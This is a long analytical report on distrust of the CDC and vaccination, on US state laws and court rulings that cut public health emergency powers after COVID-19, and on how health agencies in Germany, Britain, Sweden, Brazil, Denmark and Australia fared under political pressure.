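People who distrusted the CDC were much less likely to get vaccinated. Dudley and colleagues surveyed 2,546 adults in 2021 and found that 77 percent had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Their figures imply that about 87 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans were vaccinated. The gap by trust was wider, with about 95 percent of the more trusting half vaccinated and 61 percent of the rest.

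Dudley and colleagues express the gap by trust as an odds ratio of 11.4. Trusting people were about one and a half times as likely to be vaccinated, not 11 times, because most people with low trust in the CDC also got vaccinated. In December 2020, half of adults were uncertain about the vaccine or unlikely to get it, so many of them must have changed their minds.

The comparison does not adjust for age, income or education, all of which also affected vaccination. Refusing a vaccine could itself have caused distrust, since people who refuse one have a motive to think badly of the agency recommending it. Still, among unvaccinated people who were undecided, 79 percent believed that politics influenced vaccine recommendations more than science did, and 86 percent distrusted the speed of the vaccines' development.

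Some of this suspicion was older than the pandemic. Romer and Jamieson (2023), in *The role of conspiracy mindset in reducing support for child vaccination*, surveyed a national panel of 1,941 adults from April 2021 to March 2022. People who believed at the start, for example, that secret plots control much of our lives were later less willing to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for young children. In earlier research, they had found that people with this outlook already doubted government health authorities a year before the pandemic. Some of them would probably have refused vaccination whatever Trump had said about the CDC.

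However, this outlook is difficult to separate from partisan attack. Romer and Jamieson also asked about three conspiracy theories concerning the pandemic, including that FDA officials had delayed COVID-19 treatments because they opposed Trump's reelection and that CDC officials had exaggerated the danger to damage his presidency. Trump himself had accused the FDA of being part of the "deep state", so a loyal supporter might agree with the first statement without being prone to conspiracy theories in general.

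Distrust also extended beyond government agencies. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of 443,455 people, reports that trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024, and that it fell substantially in every social group. People with lower trust were also less likely to be vaccinated. Low trust in the CDC may therefore often be part of a wider distrust of medicine, and repairing the agency's reputation might not be enough to persuade such people. They still seem to trust doctors they know, since Melchinger and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own doctors rose between 2022 and 2024.

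Deaths are even harder to trace to distrust. According to *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy*, which summarizes research on where the virus spread, counties that favored Trump suffered less than others early in the pandemic. By March 2021, the same counties had lower vaccination rates and were suffering more.

Age and access to hospitals differ between counties and affect death rates, but they change too slowly to easily produce a reversal. The timing of the epidemic could have produced one, because the virus reached large, mostly Democratic cities first and rural areas later. County figures also don't show whether the people who died were Trump voters or had refused the vaccine.

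Vaccination cannot be the whole explanation. States with Republican governors had lower death rates in the first months, but that pattern reversed in June and July 2020, before vaccines were available outside trials. Those states also had looser restrictions that year. In a July poll, 48 percent of Republicans and 86 percent of Democrats said they always wore a mask when they went out and might meet people. Republicans who went without masks that summer may have distrusted the CDC, but they may also have lived where few people were sick yet or where the governor did not require masks.

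## US statutes and court rulings: how health officials' powers were cut

Between the start of the pandemic and the autumn of 2021, state legislators in much of the United States took away some of health officers' legal powers, and judges began to read others narrowly. From 2025, another group of states, mostly led by Democrats, reduced the CDC's influence by no longer tying their vaccine rules to its advice.

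### Counting the laws

The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University counted the states where a law limiting emergency orders by the governor or state health officials had taken effect since January 2021. It found 11 by June 17, 2021 (*More states are passing laws limiting authority to respond to public health*, 2021), 19 by early November (Moran-McCabe, *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, 2021), and 21 by May 20, 2022 (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, second edition of the same brief, 2022).

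In September 2021, *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*, by Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News), had already counted more states than Temple's tracking did. It found at least 26 that had permanently weakened government authority to protect public health. It used a wider definition that included bans on vaccine requirements, for example, while Temple left out laws that limited only local officials. Iowa is not on Temple's list because it barred schools from requiring masks but did not limit the governor's emergency orders.

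Temple's researchers later built a fuller dataset (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2023). Between January 2021 and May 2022, legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority, and 191 became law in 43 states and the District of Columbia. Sixty-five of these laws, in 25 states, limited emergency authority, and 17, in 12 states, strengthened public health. Most of the 191 regulated particular measures, such as vaccination, and the dataset does not separate those that restricted a measure from those that supported it. The 43 states therefore cannot all be counted as having cut officials' powers.

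A study in the medical journal BMJ also counted 65 laws, though different ones. It covered restrictions that would outlast COVID-19, according to Stanford Health Policy's summary, *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024).

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moran-McCabe and Baumle | States with a law in effect limiting emergency orders by governors or state health officials | 21 states by May 2022 |
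| KFF Health News | States that permanently weakened authority to protect public health | At least 26 states by September 2021 |
| Center for Public Health Law Research | Enacted laws limiting emergency authority | 65 laws in 25 states, January 2021 to May 2022 |
| Stanford Health Policy | Enacted restrictions extending beyond the pandemic | 65 laws in 24 states, January 2021 to April 2023 |

Temple's center belongs to Act for Public Health, a partnership that helps health departments respond to such laws. That is a reason to treat the center's warnings about the laws' effects with some care, but anyone can check its counts against the published statutes.

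### How the laws work

Some laws, including Utah's, limit how long emergency orders can last. Moran-McCabe and Baumle found that Utah is the only state to restrict both state and local health officials in all four ways they tracked: whether officials can issue an order, how long it lasts, what it covers and who can end it. In August 2021 the Salt Lake County Council overturned a school mask order that the county's top health official had issued earlier that week.

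The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* describes a similar time limit in Kentucky, where a governor's order restricting schools, businesses or worship expires after 30 days unless the legislature extends it. The limit shifts the burden of assembling a majority from the order's opponents to its supporters, so the order lapses if the legislature is divided or absent.

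Other laws require elected officials to approve a health officer's actions. North Dakota adopted one in 2021. Three of the state's health directors had resigned the year before, so when the legislature took up its bills on health powers, the state had no director to argue against them. In Indiana, a county or city's elected legislators must approve any local health order that is stricter than the governor's, as well as any legal action to enforce it.

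David Welsh, the health officer in Ripley County, Indiana, lost much of his authority before the county commissioners had overruled him on anything. He told KFF Health News that people immediately stopped calling him to report violations because they knew the commissioners could overrule him.

A 2021 Tennessee law bars public bodies from requiring COVID-19 vaccination and lets them and schools require masks only under "severe conditions", meaning that the governor has declared an emergency and there have been at least 1,000 new infections per 100,000 residents over a rolling 14-day period. A mask rule can last no more than 14 days unless those conditions continue, and a school that requires masks must supply N95 masks to everyone over 12.

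Under this threshold, a school could require masks only once an outbreak was well advanced. The Network for Public Health Law says the threshold effectively prohibits mask rules, because Tennessee's seven-day infection rate exceeded 1,000 only in the Omicron wave. But the threshold covers 14 days, so if the law means the total over that period, about 500 infections a week would be enough.

Kansas was the first state to pass a law limiting emergency orders in 2021, and the only one to let a county replace the governor's order within its borders with a less strict one. It also gave school boards, rather than health officials, the power to close schools. Other states limited local power instead. In Florida, the governor may cancel a local measure that "unnecessarily restricts" individual rights.

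Ohio's local health boards may now isolate or quarantine only people medically diagnosed with the disease and anyone who has been in direct contact with them. Under that rule, a health officer could have lawfully isolated almost nobody in February 2020, because very few laboratories could run the CDC's test.

Legislatures passed far fewer of these limits after the spring of 2022. Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers (2024), in *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority*, found 12 laws limiting health authority between May 2022 and October 2023, compared with 65 in the previous 17 months. Four laws strengthened it.

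Most attempts to weaken school vaccine requirements failed in 2023. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2025) counted 281 bills on school vaccination and who may give vaccines between January 2023 and September 2024. Of the 45 that became law, 31 allowed more types of health workers to give vaccines.

Huang Briggs and colleagues concluded that the trend had reversed, which now looks premature. In 2025, Idaho barred most businesses and public bodies from making medical treatment, including vaccination, a condition of work or entry. That same year, Florida's surgeon general announced that the state would try to end all its vaccine requirements.

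Courts blocked a few of the limits. In Arkansas, Governor Asa Hutchinson signed a ban on most mask mandates, regretted it and asked legislators to exempt schools. They refused, but a state judge suspended the law as unconstitutional.

### Consent and speed

Supporters of the limits argue mainly that a long emergency lets one person govern without the legislature's consent. According to *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response*, Republican legislators in the state said that emergency powers were meant for acute events such as hurricanes. Jonathon Hauenschild of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group with corporate backing that promoted a model bill, said that elected governors were handing much of their authority to health officials they had appointed.

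This argument is strongest where an order required choosing between values, since voters cannot remove a health officer whose priorities they reject. Requiring legislators to renew a closure every month makes them answerable to voters for that choice. It also forces officials to reconsider whether the order is still proportionate to the danger. Supporters add that rights such as worship and assembly need protection most in an emergency, when officials are frightened and the public tends to obey them.

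Opponents concede part of this. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who led the BMJ study, wrote with her colleagues that most emergency laws were designed for short, local emergencies and do not clearly authorize long restrictions on large groups. They also thought some new procedural checks could help, such as making officials explain their orders.

Their main objection is to laws that remove a measure altogether. Of the states they examined, four banned requirements for vaccination or proof of vaccination, five banned mask mandates, seven limited business closures and 11 restricted officials' power over religious gatherings. A ban written in anger at COVID-19 rules will also apply to a disease that spreads differently or kills more children. Repealing it takes time, and several state legislatures hold regular sessions only every other year.

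Democrats in Oregon had already made this mistake in 1989, during the AIDS crisis, when the state barred employers from requiring health workers to take any future HIV vaccine. No HIV vaccine arrived, but in 2021 the law was an obstacle to requiring health workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Wayne Fawbush, a Democrat who had sponsored the law, told KFF Health News that he would not have pushed it through had he known.

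Nobody has shown how many infections or deaths the limits caused. In 2022, Moran-McCabe and Baumle found no evaluations of the limits, and they acknowledged that researchers could not yet say with certainty which pandemic measures worked, or how well. The main argument against the bans is therefore that nobody knows which measures the next epidemic will require. The case against time limits is weaker if the legislature can meet quickly enough to renew an order that is working.

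### Which states acted

Party control of the legislature is the best simple predictor of which states limited emergency orders. In 2021, Republicans had majorities in both chambers in about 30 states, and 18 of those are among the 21 states on Temple's list. Democrats controlled the legislature in 18 states, and only two of those, New York and New Jersey, are on the list. The remaining state on the list is Alaska, where a bipartisan coalition ran the lower house.

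Some of the exceptions are also related to who held power. Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin are not on the list. They had Republican legislatures, but their Democratic governors could veto bills. Courts still limited emergency orders in Michigan and Wisconsin, and Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution to shorten emergency declarations. In South Dakota, where the Republican governor had imposed very few restrictions, legislators introduced no bill of this kind in 2021.

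Legislators of both parties had reasons to resent being left out, and some opposed governors of their own party. Republican legislators in North Dakota and Indiana overrode vetoes by Republican governors, and Democratic legislators in New York withdrew special powers they had granted Governor Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat.

ALEC's campaign may explain the wording of the bills better than it explains where they passed. It gave legislators a model bill and some arguments, and probably sped up the process, but it could not give them the votes they needed. KFF Health News found that the model had apparently inspired dozens of bills. Legislators in 47 states introduced bills to limit the powers of governors or state health officials in 2021, but fewer than half of those states had such a law in effect by May 2022.

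The role of distrust is harder to assess. Republicans had lost much of their trust in the CDC by the end of 2020, and most of the laws followed in the spring of 2021, as we would expect if distrust had caused them. However, most state legislatures meet in the spring anyway. Distrust probably made the laws popular with Republican voters, but Republicans in states without such laws distrusted the CDC too. No one has yet published a comparison that separates distrust from party control, so the ranking is based only on simple counts.

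### What the courts decided

Most people who sued over pandemic orders lost. Mello, David Jiang and Wendy Parmet, a law professor at Northeastern University, studied decisions from March 2020 to March 2023. Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that challengers won on at least one claim in 112 of more than 1,000 lawsuits. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (2024), which draws on more than 1,200 decisions, cites a review by Parmet and Khalik that found most state courts continued to interpret state health powers broadly.

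These totals understate the challengers' success, because a single supreme court ruling can bind officials for decades and so matter more than a hundred defeats in lower courts. The important victories came in cases about religious liberty or about whether an official had exceeded the powers a legislature had granted.

Wisconsin's supreme court accepted a claim of the second kind. State law allowed the health department to take all emergency measures necessary to control contagious disease. In April 2020 the department's head, Andrea Palm, relied on that law to extend an order that kept most people at home and closed many businesses. The Republican-led legislature sued, and on May 13 four of the court's seven justices ruled against her in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*. They held that an order binding everyone in the state was a rule, so Palm should have used a procedure that lets legislators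 review it. They also held that much of the order went beyond what the statute allowed. One of the court's conservatives was among the three dissenters.

At first the US Supreme Court left pandemic restrictions to the states. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in 2020 that unelected judges should not second-guess officials accountable to the people. After Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg that autumn, the court began to side with worshippers. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* it blocked New York's limits on attendance at worship because the state treated some comparable secular activities less strictly. Officials could keep such a limit only if it was the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose. Lawyers have since used this reasoning to challenge childhood vaccine laws that allow medical exemptions but not religious ones. A federal court in Mississippi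 accepted the argument in 2023, while an appeals court rejected it in a case from Connecticut.

The rulings on federal agencies depended on old statutes. The CDC's main quarantine law, from 1944, lets the agency make the regulations it judges necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The law then lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination and similar steps, ending with "other measures" the agency judges necessary.

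In September 2020, under Trump, the CDC used this law to stop landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay. It reasoned that evicted people would crowd into shelters or relatives' homes and spread the virus. Congress extended the moratorium once for a short period, and the CDC then renewed it several times on its own authority. In June 2021 the Supreme Court let it continue, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whose vote decided the matter, wrote that the CDC had exceeded its powers and that any extension past July would need a new law from Congress. Congress did not pass one, but on August 3 the CDC issued a slightly narrower moratorium.

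The court blocked the CDC's eviction moratorium on August 26 in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority reasoned that the steps listed in the statute all act directly on the disease, by finding, isolating or destroying it, whereas evictions affect it only indirectly. If "other measures" covered evictions, the majority argued, the CDC could do almost anything in the name of health, including ordering free grocery deliveries to the sick. The court said Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to grant a power that large.

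In January 2022 the court applied similar reasoning to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates dangers at work. The agency had told employers with at least 100 staff to require either vaccination or regular testing and masks. The majority held that Congress had authorized the agency to deal with workplace hazards, and that COVID-19 was a risk people faced everywhere. The decision drew widespread criticism, including from doctors, according to *Projected Health Outcomes Associated With 3 US Supreme Court Decisions in 2022*. But on the same day the court allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at hospitals and clinics that take federal money, because the law on those payments lets the health secretary set conditions to protect patients.

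In April 2022 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, struck down the CDC's order requiring masks on planes, trains and buses. The government argued that masks counted as "sanitation", which the 1944 law lists as a permitted step. Mizelle ruled that the word meant cleaning things, so it did not cover a rule to keep people from spreading germs. She also faulted the CDC for skipping public comment and explaining the order poorly. Her ruling limited the CDC more severely than the Supreme Court's reasoning about evictions required, because masks on a crowded plane are much more directly connected with infection than unpaid rent is.

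### Why broad wording became a weakness

Congress wrote "other measures" into the 1944 law because it could not predict what a future epidemic would demand. For decades the vague wording left the CDC room to act, because courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts now require clear authorization from Congress before an agency does something of great economic or political significance. A phrase as broad as "other measures" does not clearly authorize any particular action, so it gives the CDC less legal support as the action gets larger.

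Mello and her colleagues object that this requires legislators to foresee every emergency. The objection has merit, since Congress added the catchall because it could not foresee them all. But the government's reading was also seriously flawed. If the CDC director's judgment were the only limit, no court could ever have found a health measure outside the agency's powers. A middle reading, in which the catchall covers only steps that directly interrupt transmission, would have ruled out the moratorium and probably allowed the mask order.

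The CDC's eviction moratorium was overreach in the legal sense, though the first version is easier to excuse because the statute's text seemed to support it and the agency had no ruling to guide it. The CDC issued the August 2021 version after a justice whose vote was decisive had said it would be unlawful. Biden had also acknowledged beforehand that most constitutional scholars expected it to fail. He was trying to keep tenants housed during the Delta wave, but the resulting case let the Supreme Court narrow the CDC's main statute in ways that affect future epidemics.

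After the government ended most vaccine mandates, the Justice Department asked courts to vacate the rulings against them, which removes their force as precedents. Public Health Law Watch's *Spotlights 2023* (2023) reports that some of these requests succeeded. An appeals court also vacated Mizelle's decision once the mask order had expired. The Supreme Court's two rulings still stand, and in 2024 the court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. Congress could still rewrite the 1944 law to list masks, testing and quarantine explicitly, but the parties are deeply divided over these measures.

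In *Judicial Trends in the Era of Covid-19* (2023), Lawrence Gostin, a scholar of health law, argues that the courts have put public health in peril. That seems right about the CDC's power to give orders, but too strong for state officials, who won most of their cases. Mello welcomes the litigation in one respect, because she thinks judges can reasonably ask officials for evidence as an emergency wears on, for example on why churches are riskier than shops. A health department that publishes its reasons in advance is better prepared for a lawsuit and lets skeptical citizens check those reasons.

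### States that stopped following the CDC

The CDC's influence over vaccination came from states' willingness to adopt its advice, and court rulings did not affect it. Many states had written the recommendations of the CDC or its advisory committee, ACIP, into their own laws. Depending on the state, these recommendations determined which vaccines a pharmacist could give without a prescription, what insurers had to cover or what schools could require. States did not have to review the evidence themselves, but if ACIP changed its advice, their rules could change without anyone in the state voting on it.

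Kennedy dismissed ACIP's members in June 2025. That autumn, pharmacies in several states would not give the new COVID-19 vaccines without a prescription, partly because of these laws. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue joint vaccine recommendations. California also changed its law so that its health department, drawing on advice from medical societies, could depart from ACIP's future recommendations. Of the roughly 30 states that rejected the CDC's shortened childhood schedule, some rewrote statutes, but others only issued guidance, which a new governor could easily withdraw.

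Democrats had been the CDC's most loyal supporters through the pandemic, and many of the officials who now rejected its vaccine schedule had defended its advice in 2021. They rejected the schedule because they objected to political control of the agency, whereas Republican legislators in 2021 had mostly objected to orders and how long they lasted. The earlier laws took power away from health officials, while states that dropped the CDC's schedule usually gave more power to their own health departments.

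The CDC lost no legal authority when states stopped tying their vaccine rules to its advisory committee, ACIP, because it had never had the power to set those rules. It did lose states' reliance on the committee, which is probably harder to recover. A court could restore the old ACIP, but a state that tied its laws to the committee again would be trusting every future health secretary not to interfere with it.

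States can't replace everything the federal recommendations do. For example, they can't decide what the Vaccines for Children program buys. Federal law also stops states from regulating the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and those plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work. A state can recommend a new vaccine and let pharmacists give it, but it can't make those plans pay for it.

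## Comparisons between countries: whether independence protects an agency

Neither the CDC director nor the FDA commissioner has legal protection from removal. Comparing their agencies with those in other countries is a rough test of whether legal independence would have protected them from politicization, because some countries gave their health agencies more independence than the United States did and others gave them less. A law can make an agency more independent by stopping politicians from dismissing its head, letting it decide on measures itself, or requiring it to publish its advice, and a country may have one of these without the others.

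### Germany: an institute under a ministry

Germany's Robert Koch Institute (RKI) does much of what the CDC does in the United States. The Bundesregierung's *Konsequenzen aus der Veröffentlichung des kompletten Datensatzes aller Sitzungsprotokolle des Robert Koch-Instituts* (2025), a written answer from the federal government to parliament, describes it as an authority under the health ministry that works "scientifically independently". The ministry also supervises the technical content of the institute's work, so in practice the institute is only as independent as the minister allows. The states had the power to order measures such as mask rules, according to the Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung der Protokolle des Robert-Koch-Instituts zum Corona-Krisenstab* (2024), an earlier answer to parliament.

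Outsiders can judge how this worked because the minutes of the RKI's crisis team became public. Multipolar, an online magazine, sued for them and in March 2024 published more than 200 documents, with over a thousand passages blacked out. The RKI's leadership had chosen the redactions. The RKI released a nearly complete version of the same minutes in May, and in July the journalist Aya Velázquez published the full set up to 2023, which an unnamed source had given her.

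The accusation that attracted the most attention at first was also the weakest. Some readers suspected that a politician had given the signal to publish the RKI's new risk rating, which rose from "moderate" to "high" on March 17, 2020. The crisis team had noted the day before that the new rating was ready and that someone, whose name was blacked out, would give the signal. The government said this person worked at the RKI, whose president and vice-president had prepared the rating.

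The vice-president was Lars Schaade, who now runs the RKI. In his *ergänzende schriftliche Stellungnahme* (supplementary written statement) to a parliamentary commission on the pandemic, Schaade (2026) cites that week's figures. Reported cases rose from 1,139 on March 9 to 6,012 on March 16, doubling about every three days, and reported deaths rose from 2 to 13. He is defending his own decision, but the RKI published these numbers daily at the time, and they are a sufficient reason for the change.

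Later entries show political pressure more clearly. In May 2020 ministers wanted a fixed threshold of 35 new infections per 100,000 residents as a possible trigger for local restrictions. RKI staff noted that they largely rejected such indicators on technical grounds, and that politicians were pressing for them but had not issued a formal instruction. One objection was that German counties range from about 50,000 to 300,000 people. In a county of 50,000, 18 infections in one nursing home would cross the threshold, even if the virus was spreading nowhere else. The government later confirmed that the health ministry and the chancellor's office had set the number.

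Choosing a trigger is a political decision, so ministers were entitled to make it against advice, but the risk rating was supposed to be the RKI's own judgment. On June 29, 2020, the crisis team recorded an instruction from the ministry not to change the rating before July 1. When members of parliament asked how often this had happened, the government replied that the RKI usually told the ministry about changes in advance and that nobody had documented the number of consultations.

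The most serious entries date from early 2022, when Karl Lauterbach was health minister. According to excerpts from the minutes that members of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) took from press reports, the ministry refused to let the RKI lower the risk rating from "very high" to "high". Staff also wrote that lowering it earlier might look like a signal of de-escalation and was therefore "politically not desired". The ministry said it had made the decision jointly with the RKI because hospitals were still at risk. The German government adds that individual remarks in the minutes do not necessarily represent the institute's agreed position.

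If the quotations are fair, this was political control, though it was probably lawful because the ministry supervised the institute. Lauterbach first said, in March 2024, that politicians did not interfere in the institute's scientific assessments, then said in August that the institute had made recommendations while the ministry held political responsibility. The second account is defensible, but people who heard the first had taken the rating to be the scientists' opinion.

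The minutes also show that subordination could keep staff from correcting a minister even without an order to stay quiet. In November 2021, RKI staff noted that the phrase "pandemic of the unvaccinated" was technically incorrect. They added that Jens Spahn, Lauterbach's predecessor, used it at every press conference, presumably on purpose, and that it could hardly be corrected.

*RKI-Protokolle* reports that Wolfgang Kubicki, deputy leader of the Free Democrats, who were then in the governing coalition, responded to the minutes by accusing Lauterbach of telling untruths. He was attacking a minister over specific documents, while the AfD also attacked the institute. The press release *Christina Baum*, from the AfD's parliamentary group, claims that the RKI was never independent and hid the truth to support an "authoritarian" regime, and it demands independent institutions. The institute's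 subordination therefore gave its opponents a fair complaint, which they could combine with much wilder ones.

The best German data by party concern vaccines rather than the RKI. *Vaccination readiness and political party preference in Germany* (Magnus, Dammann and Lüdecke, 2025) reports a survey of 2,191 eligible voters, grouped by how they had voted in 2021. Respondents rated statements from 1 (disagree completely) to 4 (agree completely), including that vaccinations are safe and that they always trust state authorities to decide about vaccination in the public's interest. After adjustment for age, gender and education, average trust was 3.24 among Green voters, 3.18 among Christian Democrats, 2.88 among Free Democrats and 2.23 among AfD voters.

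The survey ended on March 5, 2024, two weeks before Multipolar published the minutes, so their publication cannot have caused the gap. Christian Democratic voters were more trusting than Free Democratic voters, even though the Christian Democrats were in opposition and the Free Democrats were in government, so trust did not simply depend on whether a voter's party was in power. In the United States, by contrast, both parties' ratings of the CDC shifted when the presidency passed from one party to the other.

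AfD voters made up about a ninth of the people whose answers Magnus and colleagues compared, so most German voters backed parties whose supporters still trusted vaccination. That share may have grown, since the AfD roughly doubled its vote in the 2025 election. Some people may have chosen the party in 2021 because they already distrusted vaccines. Lothar Wieler, who led the RKI for most of the pandemic, told parliament that public trust and support had declined as the pandemic went on, according to the Bundestag's *Leistungsfähigkeit des Gesundheitssystems, Impfstrategie und Forschung* (2026).

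### Britain: abolition without a vote

Public Health England (PHE) had no more legal protection than the RKI. It was an executive agency, a part of the health department with its own chief executive but no founding statute. An agreement with the department left PHE free to speak about the evidence, but the health secretary, Matt Hancock, could break it up without a vote in Parliament. He announced on August 18, 2020, that he would do so, and PHE's work on infectious disease went to a new body, now called the UK Health Security Agency.

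PHE had made mistakes. For months its daily death count included anyone in England who had ever tested positive and later died, whatever the cause. Correcting this removed more than 5,000 deaths from the British total. Hancock argued that the country needed one body focused on threats such as pandemics. Critics replied that ministers shared the blame for the early shortage of tests and were punishing PHE before any inquiry had assigned fault. Ministers are allowed to reorganize their own departments, so abolishing PHE was not necessarily an act of political control. But the new agency has the same legal status as PHE, and its leaders know that ministers abolished PHE.

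Much of the important advice came instead from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a temporary committee of scientists. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, found in its first report, in 2024, that before the pandemic ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough. In its second report, in 2025, it found that the government had limited the value of SAGE's work by failing to state clear objectives. Without clear objectives, scientists have to guess which options to examine, and may end up choosing between values themselves.

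British ministers often said in 2020 that they were following the science, which made it hard to tell advice from policy. Publishing the minutes of SAGE's meetings helped, because the prime minister, Boris Johnson, could still reject its advice but could no longer appear to be following it when he did. On September 21 SAGE recommended considering a short national lockdown, but the government chose milder restrictions. When the minutes appeared on October 12, voters could see that ministers had rejected the advice, and the opposition leader, Keir Starmer, called for the lockdown the next day.

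There is too little polling on PHE by party to compare with the American figures. In the summer of 2020, the Pew Research Center asked people whether their own country had dealt well with the virus. In Britain, 46 percent said yes, about the same as in the United States, compared with 71 percent in Sweden, 88 percent in Germany, 94 percent in Australia and 95 percent in Denmark. Pew asked about countries, not their agencies, so these figures cannot show how Britons felt about PHE.

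### Brazil and Sweden: agencies with more freedom

Brazil's drug regulator, Anvisa, comes closest to the model many reformers want. The president nominates its five directors and the Senate approves them, but they serve fixed terms and can lose their posts only through resignation, a final court conviction or disciplinary proceedings. President Jair Bolsonaro, who played down the virus and said he would not be vaccinated, could not dismiss them for approving a vaccine.

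Anvisa's head, Antonio Barra Torres, was a navy doctor and an ally of Bolsonaro, who had nominated him. In January 2021 the agency's directors unanimously authorized two vaccines, including the Chinese-developed CoronaVac, which Bolsonaro had repeatedly disparaged. In December they approved Pfizer's vaccine for children aged five to 11. Bolsonaro said he wanted to publish the names of those responsible, and staff received threats. He later asked what interest lay behind the decision. Barra Torres stayed in office after replying with an open letter that told Bolsonaro to order an investigation if he had evidence of corruption and otherwise to retract the remark.

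The health ministry had no such protection, and Bolsonaro dismissed one health minister in April 2020 after they disagreed about distancing. The next resigned within a month. Under their successor, an army general, the ministry recommended chloroquine for mild cases, and in June it stopped publishing the cumulative number of deaths until the Supreme Court ordered it to resume.

The comparison between Anvisa and Brazil's health ministry is the best evidence here that removal protection limits political control, because both bodies faced the same president and epidemic in the same year. It is only suggestive, since approving products is a different job from running a ministry. Stephen Hahn, who had no removal protection as FDA commissioner, also resisted the White House over vaccine standards. Bolsonaro's government could still slow the use of Anvisa's findings. After Anvisa approved the children's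 vaccine, the health ministry held a public consultation before it would begin vaccinating.

Sweden's Public Health Agency had a different kind of independence. The constitution forbids ministers to tell an agency how to decide a particular case or apply the law in it. The government may direct an agency's general policy, but it customarily defers to the experts. The agency therefore largely set the country's strategy in 2020, relying more on recommendations than on orders. Its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, explained the strategy at regular press conferences and became its public face.

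Autonomy made it hard to claim that politicians were rewriting the agency's advice, but it also left the agency to answer for the results. In June 2020, when Sweden had far more deaths per person than its neighbors, Jimmie Åkesson, leader of the right-wing populist Sweden Democrats, called for Tegnell to resign. An Ipsos poll for the newspaper Dagens Nyheter found that confidence in the agency fell from 68 percent in October to 52 percent in December, during a second wave that was more severe than the agency had expected.

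Sweden's official Corona Commission concluded in 2022 that the country had been broadly right to rely mainly on voluntary measures but should have acted earlier and more firmly in the first months. It also criticized the government for depending too heavily on one agency, whose head alone was ultimately responsible for its assessments. This is a warning about an unusual kind of overreach, in which elected leaders handed the agency the choice between lives and liberties.

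### Denmark and Australia: who decides and what people can read

The Danish Health Authority, by contrast, is subordinate to a minister. In March 2020 the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, closed schools and much of public life even though the authority had not recommended closing so much. Parliament unanimously passed an emergency law that gave the health minister sweeping powers for a year. An early draft of its replacement would have allowed compulsory vaccination in some circumstances, and people protested outside parliament for days.

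The government dropped that provision. Under the law that took effect in March 2021, an expert commission recommends whether to classify a disease as a critical threat to society and what to do about it. The minister must then take the main measures to a parliamentary committee, and cannot proceed if a majority objects. Elected politicians from several parties therefore share responsibility for restrictions, which leaves less reason to blame the adviser for them, though the law made no one at the health authority harder to dismiss.

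Danes generally continued to trust their health authorities, but the law explains little of that trust, because almost everyone already approved of the country's response in the summer of 2020, months before the law passed. The main scandal of the Danish pandemic also concerned politicians. In November 2020 the government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink because of a mutated virus, then admitted that it had lacked the legal authority to include healthy herds. The agriculture minister resigned, and the health authority kept its reputation.

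In Australia, the states imposed most restrictions. Victoria's chief health officer, Brett Sutton, and his deputies signed the state's orders themselves. In September 2020, about a month after Melbourne's night curfew began, Sutton said it had not been his idea, and the premier, Daniel Andrews, said he had made the decision. In late 2021, Victoria passed a law that gave the health minister the power to make pandemic orders and required publication of the chief health officer's advice and the reasons for each order.

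A federal inquiry reported in 2024 that trust had declined and that Australians might not accept similar measures again. The Australian Centre for Disease Control, which the government had promised before the inquiry began, started work as a statutory agency in January 2026. It advises governments and publishes its advice by default. Its design reflects what reformers now think would help, but it has not yet been tested by a pandemic or a hostile prime minister.

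### The cases that do not fit

The table shows the arrangements during the pandemic, except for the Danish law of 2021 and Australia's new agency. The percentages for 2020 are from Pew, except for the Swedish agency's own rating.

| Agency | Who appoints and dismisses the head | Who decides measures | Must it publish advice? | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Public Health England | Health department; no statutory protection | Ministers | No; SAGE minutes appeared from May 2020 | 46% approved of the country's response in 2020; little party data on the agency |
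| Germany: Robert Koch Institute | Federal government; ministry supervises the work | Mostly the states | No general duty; minutes came out through a lawsuit and a leak | 88% approved of the response in 2020; AfD voters much less trusting of vaccines in 2024 |
| Sweden: Public Health Agency | Government, usually for a fixed term; hard to dismiss early | Government and agency, with the agency leading in practice | Most documents are open on request | Confidence in the agency fell from 68% to 52% in late 2020 |
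| Brazil: Anvisa | President nominates, Senate approves; dismissal only for stated causes | Anvisa approves products; states and cities ordered most restrictions | Directors' meetings are generally public | Little polling on the agency itself |
| Denmark: Danish Health Authority | Government; ordinary civil service rules | Minister, subject to a parliamentary committee since 2021 | The expert commission's recommendations go to the committee | 95% approved of the response in 2020; trust in health authorities stayed high |
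| Australia: Centre for Disease Control | Government, under a statute | Mostly the states | Yes, by default | Too new to judge |

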